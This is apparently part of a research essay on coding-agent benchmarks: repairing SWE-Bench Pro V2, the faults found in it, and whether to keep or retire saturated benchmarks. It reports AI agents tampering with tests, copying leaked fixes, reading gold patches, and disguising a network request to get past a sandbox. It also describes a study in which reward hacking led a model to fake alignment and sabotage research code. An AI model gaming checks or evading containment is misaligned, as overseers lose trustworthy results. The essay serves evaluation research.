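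A model can also acquire the habit without being rewarded for it. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example trajectories, often from another model. Wang (2026) studied this with Countdown-Code, a small environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the test that checks the answer. Models learned to tamper even when only a small fraction of the example trajectories included tampering. Poolside, for example, trains on trajectories from an open model that it uses as a teacher. If a teacher looks up fixes, its students may learn to do the same, even if the developer has sealed its own training tasks.

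The cleanest way to separate the explanations would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, make the fixes accessible to only one copy, and then give both a sealed test like Gui's. If the copy with access to the fixes searched more, the leak would be the cause, because both copies would have had the same practice at finding information. The Qwen team's comparison comes close, but it varied the penalty rather than access to the fixes.

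Two changes to Gui's test would be easier to make. One is to clearly ban searching for existing fixes, so that unclear instructions couldn't explain any searches that remained. The other is to use newly written tasks in private projects and tell the model that no fix exists anywhere. An agent that searched only to be resourceful would then have no reason to look, but one with a strong habit of searching might continue. Gui has published his traces, so others can at least check which of the flagged searches were ordinary work.

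The Qwen runs are strong evidence that one model learned to rely on shortcuts because of the rewards it received in training. The same explanation is plausible but unproven for the nine models in Gui's study.

### When no honest answer can pass

*ImpossibleBench* avoids having to judge whether a given search was legitimate by using tasks whose instructions contradict their tests. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass shows that the model satisfied the tests instead of the instructions. The benchmark reports the share of passes as a cheating rate. In the reward formula, q is zero for these tasks, and every rewarded attempt is a shortcut.

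This measures a willingness to satisfy the grader at the expense of the request, which matters more for real work than a tendency to look things up. A user whose tests contain a mistake would want to know, but training that rewards only passing tests gives a model no reward for reporting it. A cheating rate still needs some interpretation, though. When a project's tests disagree with a written description, programmers often trust the tests, because somebody has run them and descriptions go out of date. A model that does the same and says so behaves quite differently from one that passes the tests silently, but both count as cheating.

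*EvilGenie* (2025) tested commercial coding agents as well as models in a basic scaffold. It found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and what it calls misaligned behaviour by both of them and Google's Gemini CLI. So the behaviour isn't confined to research scaffolds, though the study predates the current models.

### Whether the habit spreads beyond coding

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also learn to misbehave in other ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) investigated this. The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text and told it about ways to cheat, either in additional documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs that were vulnerable to those methods.

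The model learned to cheat, as expected. But it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it in Claude Code to work on the software for their own study, it attempted sabotage. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but not when it worked as an agent.

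One remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit it, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The harm therefore seems to come less from the exploit than from rewarding the model for something it had reason to regard as wrong. If so, the wording of a training prompt matters for more than fairness, because a ban that the model is rewarded for breaking could be worse than no ban.

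Yudelson and Ivanov later got a milder result, in which two models learned to exploit graders but didn't become egregiously misaligned. They used reinforcement learning alone, whereas Anthropic first gave its model knowledge of the exploits. Their models were also finished products that had already been through safety training, unlike Anthropic's. Either difference, or the choice of tasks, could explain why the results differed.

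The models in both experiments learned to exploit graders, so a reader can judge a coding score without settling that dispute. Even if a developer says it kept a benchmark's tasks out of training, its model may still have learned to exploit graders from thousands of similar ones. It helps to ask the developer whether it removed later repository history from its training tasks, whether the model had web access during training, and whether anyone read the attempts that earned rewards.

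## Repairing a benchmark and its grading

SWE-Bench Pro had faults in its tests, containers and grader. Scale AI, which owns the benchmark, has repaired it, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes the work in enough detail for another maintainer to follow.

### Finding the faulty tasks

The team went through all 731 public tasks three times. It first repaired 40 container images, some because their gold patches included test files. An automated audit then flagged 387 tasks, over half of the benchmark, and engineers revised these in batches until about 700 of the 731 passed the same audit. At this stage the team also removed later commit history from the images and blocked network access, because a frontier model had copied 351 of its solutions from GitHub.

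The third round used two audits. In the artifact audit, a language model read each task's instruction, tests and gold patch without running anything. It looked for six kinds of mismatch, such as a file that the tests read but nobody creates. This audit, whose results a human auditor reviewed, flagged 161 tasks. In the failure audit, the team ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two scaffolds, and had another model read every failed run and judge whether the solver or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed. Some defects show up only when a capable model writes a reasonable patch and the tests reject it.

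Twenty-three contracted engineers, each working in a language they write professionally, then reviewed all 200 flagged tasks. This took 404 hours, or about two hours a task. They recorded whether each claim was right, partly right or wrong, and cited the line that decided it. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. In 26 of those, the model had flagged the instruction as giving away the solution, the kind of claim that was most often wrong.

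When an engineer edited an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check because an editor who knows what the tests require can easily think a sentence is clearer than it is. A pass shows that one careful reader can write a working solution from the text, though a solution based on another reasonable reading might still fail. If the 404 hours include this blind work, the engineers did it quickly, given that the benchmark's gold patches average over 100 lines.

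### What the team repaired and what it discarded

A final review covered every task, including those that neither audit had flagged. The table counts each task once, under the defect that its main edit addressed.

| Defect | Usual effect | Repaired and kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | Correct patches fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct patches fail | 10 | 5 |
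| Faulty grader or environment | Correct patches fail | 228 | 19 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak or check incidental details | Wrong patches pass | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |
| Total | | 391 | 89 |

The other 251 tasks changed only through repairs to the grading code that all tasks share. V2 therefore has 391 + 251 = 642 tasks.

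The team repaired or discarded 480 tasks, 66% of the original set, but that figure doesn't measure how many were broken. For 223 of them, the only individual change was to grading files, and the paper doesn't report how many of those had been graded wrongly. Excluding the grader and miscellaneous categories leaves 212 tasks, 29% of the original set, that had a fault in their instruction or tests. This is close to OpenAI's outside estimate that about 30% were broken, though the two figures may not refer to the same tasks.

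A task from vuls, a security scanner, shows how an unstated requirement can make every model fail. The program had to list the applications installed on a Mac, including one whose name it couldn't read. For that application, the hidden test required "Sample", taken from the folder name "Sample.app". The original instructions said to preserve names exactly and didn't mention removing ".app", so some models returned "Sample.app" and failed. The repaired instructions say to remove it. No model configuration had solved the original task, but all five systems that the team compared solved the repaired one.

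Repairing an instruction that leaks part of the solution means removing that information. In a task from the encrypted email service Tutanota, the original instruction named the function to change and the error-handling block inside it. The new version specifies only which error the application should report when decryption fails, so the solver has to find the right place in the code.

Many grader repairs were mundane. For Go projects, the grader had been running every test in the project and sometimes ran out of memory or time. For 253 tasks, the team limited the grader to the parts of the project that contain the graded tests. For Python, the testing tool could start up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crash before running any tests, so the team capped the number at four.

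A contradiction between a task's instruction and its hidden test could be repaired only when the instruction was wrong. In one discarded task, the instruction said that a function would receive a single element of a web page, but the hidden test passed it the whole document.

### Why the engineers edited instructions and left tests alone

The engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch implements it. They never changed a test to agree with an instruction or rewrote a correct instruction to match a wrong test. Instead, they removed any task whose tests were at fault.

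The rule preserves what the benchmark measures. Relaxing a test to fit an instruction changes which patches count as solutions, and a maintainer under pressure to keep flawed tasks in the benchmark could continue relaxing tests until nearly every patch passed. Adding a missing sentence to the instruction leaves the standard for solutions unchanged and gives every solver the same information.

It is also why the team discarded so many tasks with weak tests. One task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, asked for a cache, a store of recent results. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything could pass. A few more tests might have made the task usable, but in the whole release the engineers added only one assertion (a line that checks a result), to a test for the access-control tool Teleport.

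The less visible drawback of V2 is that its instructions now contain many exact strings, values and orderings that the tests happen to enforce. A colleague asking for a feature would rarely supply all of these in advance. V2 is fairer than the original, but it tests more for the ability to follow a precise specification, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model can handle a vague request.

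### Two ways to close the same benchmark

While the model works, V2's container can reach only the model's address, and the team switches off any web tools that the scaffold runs outside the container. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a request for a software library as traffic to that address, but the request failed. The network opens again for grading because 32 tasks download components while their tests run.

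The official grade comes from a clean container. If it differs from the grade from the model's own container, the team grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean results. This guards against random failures as well as forgeries.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair by Zheng, Shang and colleagues, appeared at about the same time. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the two projects differ as follows:

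| | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | SWE-Bench Pro Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Where the search for faults began | All 731 tasks | Public issue reports and outside audits |
| Tasks with individual changes | 391 repaired, 89 discarded | 102 refined |
| Check on each repair | An engineer solves the task blind | Trial runs by models |
| Network during the run | Only the model's own address | Open except for a list of blocked sites |

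The V2 team chose these points of comparison, and they favour V2, but two of the differences matter regardless. A model that passes a trial run may remember the fix, so its pass doesn't show that the repaired instruction is sufficient. A list of blocked sites also has to cover every place where an agent might look, and blocking GitHub alone was not enough for Poolside. CAIS blocked five GitHub addresses in its own copy of the original benchmark and warned that stronger models might find ways around its fixes.

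The comparison leaves out that the smaller repair makes it easier to see the effect of blocking the leaks on its own. Only 102 tasks were refined, so most of the set should be close to the original. One model lost 186 passes and gained 15, a net loss of 171. If the run covered all 731 tasks, that is 23 percentage points, more than either of the losses Cursor measured for Opus 4.8 Max and Composer 2.5.

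### How to read a score of 99.4%

The V2 team ran 11 systems under the closed conditions and picked out 51 tasks as a Hard split. The last column below gives each system's result on the remaining 591 tasks, calculated from the other two scores.

| System | Scaffold | V2 (642 tasks) | Hard split (51) | Other 591 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% | 99.7% |
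| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% | 92.7% |
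| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% | 90.2% |

Opus 5 failed four tasks, which suggests that problems with the benchmark caused many earlier failures. The repaired tasks give some direct support for this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports on 27 tasks whose instructions were repaired. Every configuration had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

But the set of tasks also changed. Opus 5's 638 passes are 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and 87.3% of the original 731. The lower figure counts every discarded task as a failure, which is too harsh. Of the discarded tasks, 43 had weak tests, leaky instructions or miscellaneous faults, and a correct patch could probably have passed most of them. Counting all 43 as passes gives 93.2%. Discarding tasks therefore accounts for roughly 6 to 12 points of the final score.

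It was right to discard tasks that nobody could fairly pass or fail, but an increase over an old score can't then be credited entirely to the model. The closest earlier comparison is Cursor's test of Opus 4.8 Max, which scored 73.0% on the original tasks without access to the answers. The scores of 87.3% to 93.2% on the repaired tasks are 14 to 20 points higher, a difference that combines the effects of the repairs and the newer model. Running Opus 5 on the unrepaired tasks under V2's closed conditions would show how much each contributed, but the paper doesn't report such a score.

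Recall from training could also have helped the models. The V2 team acknowledges that the projects and their fixes are older than the models and that its protocol only stops retrieval during a run. There is some evidence against a large effect, because a model that recalled the vuls fix would have returned "Sample" before anyone changed the instruction, and none did. However, a task that every model passes from memory produces no failures to examine, so the repaired tasks are a poor sample for detecting recall.

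A better check would use private code. In 2025, Scale Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. The private tasks may have been harder, however. V2 revises only the public set, so it does not allow the same comparison for current models.

Finally, the 99.4% figure counts patches that pass the tests, and some of those may be wrong. V2 removed tasks with conspicuously weak tests but strengthened almost none of the remaining tests. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that strengthened tests on SWE-bench Verified rejected 17.7% of the median leading agent's passing patches. Nobody yet knows the rate on V2, which could be very different.

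### When failures guide the repair

A repair can fail to make a score more accurate even if every correction is right. Suppose a model writes correct patches for 80 of 100 tasks. The tests wrongly reject 8 of those and wrongly accept 4 of the other 20, so the model scores 76. If maintainers then review only the failures, they will find the 8 wrong rejections and raise the score to 84. The score is still off by four points, but is now too high because the 4 wrong acceptances still count.

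Medical researchers face this problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect older one. In discrepancy analysis, they retest only the people on whom the two tests disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates.

V2 was less one-sided than the example. Its artifact audit covered every task regardless of the models' results, and checked for weak tests and leaks as well as unfair requirements. But the failure audit covered only failed runs, and it used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, whose families supply seven of the 11 systems in the table. A defect that makes one of those two models fail was therefore more likely to be found than one that makes only Gemini fail.

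*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) warns that cleaning any benchmark's data with a model may favour the models most similar to it. On V2 the advantage could be about 6 points at most, which assumes that all 39 tasks the failure audit added to the list would otherwise have stayed in and that Opus 5 would have failed every one. The true effect is probably much smaller, because a missing requirement usually lowers every model's score. The two GPT-5.6 systems also scored no better than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which had no part in that audit.

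Reviewing passes as carefully as failures avoids most of the problem. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, did this for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents rerun the code behind published research. They checked whether agents whose answers were marked wrong had in fact done the task, and whether agents whose answers were marked right had skipped the work, for example by reading a result already in the files. They found that 15 of the 45 tasks had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. After the repair, the best agent still scored 100% and the next few 97.4%. Scores can evidently stay high after a repair that corrects both wrongly failed and wrongly passed answers, though Nadgir and colleagues caution that reading logs doesn't catch everything.

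They also built 19 tasks, mostly from other fields such as physics and engineering, and the leading agents did about as well on those. This is some evidence that the agents hadn't merely adapted to the original tasks. V2 has no equivalent set.

Maintainers can estimate what their audits miss by reviewing a random sample of tasks that nobody flagged. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 repair of a language benchmark that included such a control sample. The team itself repaired a benchmark for choosing the right dictionary sense of a word. Models flagged doubtful items, and three lexicographers judged each one independently. A fixed two-out-of-three rule settled the label, and the team published every individual judgment so that others could disagree.

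V2's final review also covered the whole set, and its results suggest that the audits had missed many defects. Of the 531 tasks that the third round had not flagged, at least 84 (16%) then had their instructions edited to fix a real defect. A maintainer who had stopped after the 200 rulings would have released all of these tasks with their defects.

Scale AI owns the benchmark and so has an interest in finding that it can be saved, which is another reason for caution. It had also vouched for the first version, when Deng and colleagues said that a professional engineer had reviewed every problem, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests. Yet 141 tasks turned out during the repair to have tests that required something the instruction didn't state. V2's tasks and the grade of every run are being released, so outsiders will be able to check the new version themselves.

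### What makes the Hard split hard

A task became a candidate for the Hard split if at least two of five model families failed it. Experts removed three of the 54 candidates. The systems' scores spanned 45 points on the remaining 51 tasks, compared with 12 on the full set.

Choosing tasks because models fail them also tends to select faulty tasks. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, where people have relabelled the test images twice. About 11% of all the images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 models in a group got wrong. The mislabelled share rose with the number of models required to fail.

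V2 seems to have the same problem. After choosing the Hard split, the team edited the instructions of 39 of its 51 tasks (76%) in the final review, compared with 77 of the other 591 tasks (13%). Reviewers may have read the Hard tasks more closely, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of them qualified as Hard partly because their instructions were incomplete.

Those edits have presumably removed much of the unfairness, and at least one system has solved every Hard task. The order of the systems still looks odd. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Sonnet 5 by 4 points on the other 591 tasks but loses to it by 29 on the Hard split. If the Hard tasks were just more difficult versions of the rest, we would expect the two to keep their order. The appendix doesn't name the five model families whose failures were used to select the Hard tasks. If Gemini is one of them, its low Hard score is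 partly a result of how the team chose the tasks.

The split is also small, so each task is worth 2 percentage points, and Gemini's 58.8% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 71%. The V2 team says the split can't distinguish between the top four systems.

### What a published score should state

Even one company's scores often can't be compared over time. Dong and colleagues read 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with their flagship models. Only a third of a card's results on agent benchmarks used the same benchmark, version, subset and scaffold as the results for the company's previous flagship. A few lines describing these details would let readers see when two scores aren't comparable.

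| What to state | What can happen if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The benchmark version, the date of the images, and how many tasks count towards the score | The same 638 passes can be 99.4% or 87.3% |
| The scaffold and its version, the prompt, the effort setting and the time limit | CAIS measured GPT-5.4-mini at 38.3% in one scaffold and 50.7% in another |
| What the model could reach on the network, and whether the container held later history | Opus 4.8 Max lost 14 points on the original benchmark when Cursor closed both |
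| Whether grading took place in the model's own container or a clean one | A patch that depends on a forged library can count as a pass |
| Who or what read the trajectories, how many, and what happened to passes that broke the rules | Opus 4.8 Max would fall from 87% to 32% if every retrieved fix counted as a fail |

V2 allowed 50 minutes a task, while CAIS allowed 100 on the original. Gemini reached V2's limit on 78 tasks and still passed 65 of them with what it had written by then. The other 13 make up more than a third of its 33 failures, and it might have passed some of them with more time.

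The effect of the scaffold also depends on the model, so a reader can't apply a standard correction. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds each. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5.

A score should also come with the number of attempts and a margin of error. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, for example, are two tasks apart on V2, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. Publishing the grade for each task helps most, because readers can then recalculate the score when somebody finds another faulty task.

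## Deciding when to keep, replace or withdraw a benchmark

A benchmark can stop being useful even after a good repair, because the leading models may all score near the top. Anyone who publishes or relies on its scores then has to decide whether to keep it, replace it or stop using it. In 2026 they usually replaced it, but the replacements didn't last long.

### How long each benchmark lasted

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to stop too, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until OpenAI had new tests of its own. In May, Artificial Analysis launched a Coding Agent Index combining three benchmarks, including a version of Pro. According to The Decoder, the firm replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in mid-June. In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. It named no successor but called for new benchmarks built by experienced developers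 specifically to test models.

DeepSWE was also used only briefly. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists a corrected version of DeepSWE in September and its replacement in October by FrontierCode, from the company Cognition. An upgrade of FrontierCode followed in November. The page gives no reason for dropping DeepSWE.

| Benchmark | Released | Replaced or dropped by | Time in use |
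|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | OpenAI, August 2024 (for Verified) | 10 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI, February 2026 | 18 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | 9 months |
| DeepSWE | May 2026 | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | 5 months |

A benchmark may stop separating the leading models well before these dates, which only record when decisions were made. The best score on Verified rose by more than 20 points in the year to September 2025 but by only 6 in the half-year before OpenAI stopped using it, so it separated the leading models for perhaps a year. Pro did so for less than eight months, because within that time of its release the best score had passed the roughly 76% that a model could reach without cheating. Pro scores were suspect from the first day if the containers used for testing held the later history.

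The shortening lifespans don't prove that developers are gaming benchmarks more, since models improved quickly over the same period. But replacing Verified with Pro fixed only part of what had gone wrong. Pro had harder tasks, and licences that might keep its code out of training. Like Verified, though, it took its tasks from past changes to existing projects and graded each solution with tests written to check one particular change. The same kinds of fault reappeared within a year. A replacement only delays such faults unless it changes what caused them, such as where the tasks come from or who can see them.

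Each switch also makes progress harder to track, because scores from before and after it can't be compared directly. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, the index score of Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, although the model hadn't changed. If the index was then an equal average of three benchmarks, as it is now, the model must have scored about 64 on DeepSWE, compared with 31 on Pro. Someone comparing the May and July index scores could have wrongly concluded that the model had improved.

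### Four options

| Option | Cost | Resistance to exposure | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously refreshed tasks | Low per task, since software collects them | Good against memory for a few months, poor against web searches | Yes | Little human review |
| Newly written tasks | High, since experts write each one | Good until publication | Yes, once published | Small sets that start to age on release |
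| Private sets | High, and somebody must run them for everyone else | Best, provided the fixes are private too | Mostly not | Faults go unnoticed, and owners may have an interest in the result |
| Keeping a saturated benchmark | Almost nothing | Poor if it is public | Yes | It can't rank the leading models |

**Refreshed tasks.** SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live use automated pipelines to turn new bug fixes into tasks, which lets them cover many more projects than a hand-built set. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists 1,319 tasks from 93 projects in SWE-bench-Live, compared with 12 projects in SWE-bench. According to *SWE-rebench* (2025), the benchmark's team runs every model itself, five times each, with the same prompt and minimal scaffold, so no model scores higher because it had a better scaffold. The team also marks results that a leak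 into training could have affected.

Scores on fresh tasks are low. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 17.3% on SWE-rebench. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) takes low scores on its own tasks as a sign that live benchmarks are important for measuring whether models generalise. That may be right, but faulty tasks also lower scores. Although people had reviewed every task in Pro, 29% had faulty instructions or tests, so a collection that nobody reviews by hand could easily have as high a proportion of faulty tasks.

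Fresh batches are also small. GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from 110 tasks, so its margin of error is about 7 points either way. Running each model five times averages out random variation between runs but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative batch. Although a model can't have memorised a fix made last month, it can still look it up, because the fix has to be public before the pipeline can collect it. Refreshed benchmarks therefore need the same closed containers as old ones. The SWE-rebench pipeline has also produced about 21,000 training tasks, so developers can train models on the benchmark's format.

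DeepSWE consists of newly written tasks. According to the newsletter *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, it has 113 problems in five languages, vetted by experts and with much shorter prompts than Pro's. By Datacurve's own count, DeepSWE's grader was wrong far less often than Pro's. But the benchmark needed new environments and a separate grading machine within four months of launch, so the grader still needs checking even when the tasks are new.

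The other difficulty is size, because experts can't write thousands of long tasks, and 113 is too few to separate models of similar ability. If two models each attempt the tasks once and score around 64%, their scores have to differ by about 12 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models task by task, or running several attempts, somewhat reduces the difference needed.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tests more with a few tasks by making each one much larger. The software company Replit uses it to choose models for its platform. An agent builds 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, and another agent then tests the finished products in a browser, following 544 test plans. A build counts as a success only if every plan passes. The three strongest models pass up to 98% of the plans but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

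The two figures come from the same builds, and only the scoring rule differs. An average product has 32 test plans. A model with an independent 98% chance of passing each one would deliver a perfect product only about half the time. A benchmark that looks finished under one scoring rule can therefore still separate models under a stricter one, and changing the rule takes less work than writing new tasks. But a strict rule also magnifies grading errors, because one bad test plan can fail an otherwise perfect product. Catasta says Replit validated its grading for this reason.

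Even so, the room for improvement may not last. Over three releases of one model family, the success rate on ViBench's public products rose from 3% to 53%.

### The dispute over private sets

Several companies keep tasks private to guard against exposure. Cursor built CursorBench from code that isn't public. Jain argues that this lets agents use the web and the project's history as they would at work, because there is no published fix to find. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which experts in various fields write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade whole solutions, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Scale AI keeps private 858 Pro tasks drawn from public projects, and has others drawn from 18 private codebases.

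The drawback of holding tasks back is that outsiders can't check them for faults. OpenAI, Datacurve, Poolside and Cursor all found serious problems in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its public tasks and run its containers. If the 858 held-back tasks are faulty at the same rate as the public ones, about 250 of them have a bad instruction or a bad test, and nobody outside Scale AI can tell which. Epoch AI's website labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info". FrontierCode could have worse faults, even though its label may sound better.

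Owners of private benchmarks often have a stake in the scores too. Cursor and OpenAI sell models, Cognition sells a coding agent, and Scale AI sells data to model developers. This doesn't make their scores wrong, but readers have to trust that an owner hasn't tuned its own product on the tasks, even unintentionally, because that is hard to verify when the benchmark is private. Replit's position is somewhat better, since a company that uses a benchmark to decide which model to buy loses money if the scores are misleading.

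A private benchmark can also be less private than it seems. Cognition hasn't released FrontierCode's 132 tasks, but they are changes to real open-source projects. Keeping the tasks private protects the tests and grading criteria, but at least some of the fixes remain on the web and possibly in training data. Artificial Analysis gives agents internet access on these tasks and scores an attempt zero if the agent looked up the original pull request. Any private task also has to be sent to the model, and if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the text of the task.

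FrontierCode shows why somebody might accept these drawbacks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* objects that ordinary benchmarks test whether code works but not whether it is good. FrontierCode adds criteria written by projects' maintainers. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and one that meets them all scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the other criteria. This comes closer to METR's question of what a maintainer would merge. But a language model applies the criteria, so the score depends on the model's judgements as well as on the hidden tests, and outsiders can't test the model on their own examples.

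There is surprisingly little evidence that keeping test data private makes a benchmark last longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that private test data had little effect on whether the leading models had indistinguishable scores. Only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to show much. Scores on a private benchmark can also converge because models have learned to do the tasks, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of exposure to test data. Expert curation did seem to help, but Akhtar and colleagues warn that their comparison of human-written and synthetic benchmarks is confounded by the benchmarks' ages.

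The best compromise is probably to publish part of a benchmark and hold back another part built in the same way. ViBench, for example, released eight products and held out nine. Outsiders can audit the public part to roughly estimate the fault rate in the rest, and a model that does much better on the public part has probably seen it. An independent firm can also run a private benchmark for everyone, as Artificial Analysis does with FrontierCode. This stops an owner from misreporting scores, but it doesn't replace an audit of the tests.

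### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can reach. If models are tied at a low score, the study calls this stagnation, which a better model may end. To measure how tightly the leaders cluster, the researchers divide the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R, and then compute

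saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is 1 if the models are exactly tied and approaches 0 as they separate. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be.

That count depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of tasks, which is meant to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. A 500-task benchmark is treated as though it had about 22. Suppose the top model scores 80% on such a benchmark and the fifth-ranked model scores 75%. The formula gives 0.85, which counts as high saturation, but with the real number of tasks it gives 0.03, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues report that switching to the real number leaves the benchmarks in much the same order, but only 18% of them stay in the same category. The measure is therefore useful for comparing benchmarks, but it is a poor basis for a rule that retires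 every benchmark above some value.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that retiring a benchmark as soon as its accuracy scores bunch together wastes it. On the 39 tasks of the repaired CORE-Bench, accuracy could no longer rank the best agents, but other measurements still could:

- GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.
- GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark.
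- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but the two disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A user who switched scaffolds would see different failures at the same overall rate.
- Five agents passed 93% of their tasks in repeated runs but on average reported only 32% confidence in their answers. Their confidence was no better than a guess at picking out the wrong ones, so it can't tell a user which answers to check.

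The team also tested people on 20 published papers outside the benchmark. Participants took 2.11 times as long working alone as they did with an agent. Five of the 25 solo sessions hit the three-hour limit, so the true difference is probably larger. However, all five participants had helped write the study, and they knew when they had an agent. A buyer would still learn more from an experiment like this than from a one-point gain in benchmark accuracy.

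A saturated benchmark is also still useful for measuring weaker models. Snowflake's small model, for example, still scores well below the level on Verified at which the bad tasks dominate. A saturated benchmark can also show when an update has made an agent worse. If a company updates its agent and the score falls from 97% to 85%, something has probably broken, even though a rise from 97% to 98% would mean nothing.

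All of these uses depend on models solving the tasks without shortcuts. Nadgir and colleagues removed the shortcuts from CORE-Bench before they compared costs. On the original Pro, the cheapest run might have been the one that downloaded the fix, and a model can write out a memorised patch in seconds. Anyone who keeps an old benchmark to measure efficiency therefore has to block access to the answers first, and should be wary of very fast passes on famous projects.

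### Whether the rankings carry over

The few comparisons available suggest that models stay in the same broad groupings when a new benchmark replaces an old one, but that close competitors often change order. If so, a buyer choosing between close competitors may get a different answer depending on which benchmark they use.

When Pro came out, Deng and colleagues found that the four models leading on Verified also led on Pro, at much lower scores. But the top two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, changed places between Pro's public and private tasks. GPT-5 led by 0.4 points on the public set and trailed by 2.9 on the private one. These gaps amount to about three tasks and eight tasks respectively, well within chance, so the swap is poor evidence that either model had seen the public tasks. It does show that a lead of that size is little reason to rank one model above another.

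The switch to DeepSWE had a larger effect. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, by 76 points to 73, while Claude Code with Fable 5 came first with 77. The old ranking probably placed Opus too high. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve caught Claude models reading the gold patch in SWE-Bench Pro's containers, and GPT models' scores generally fell less when Cursor blocked access to the answers. But leaked answers alone can't explain why GPT-5.5 scored only 31 on the old benchmark. Artificial Analysis called its version SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, which suggests that it consisted of the harder tasks. Such a selection tends to include a disproportionate number of faulty tasks, which a model can pass by copying the gold patch but fails if it works honestly.

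Once a benchmark is saturated, the ranking of the leading agents hardly carries over to other tasks. Nadgir and colleagues ran 12 versions of the Codex agent on both the repaired CORE-Bench and their 19 additional tasks. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is less than 0.2, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Most of the agents are only a task or two apart, so their order on either set is largely luck.

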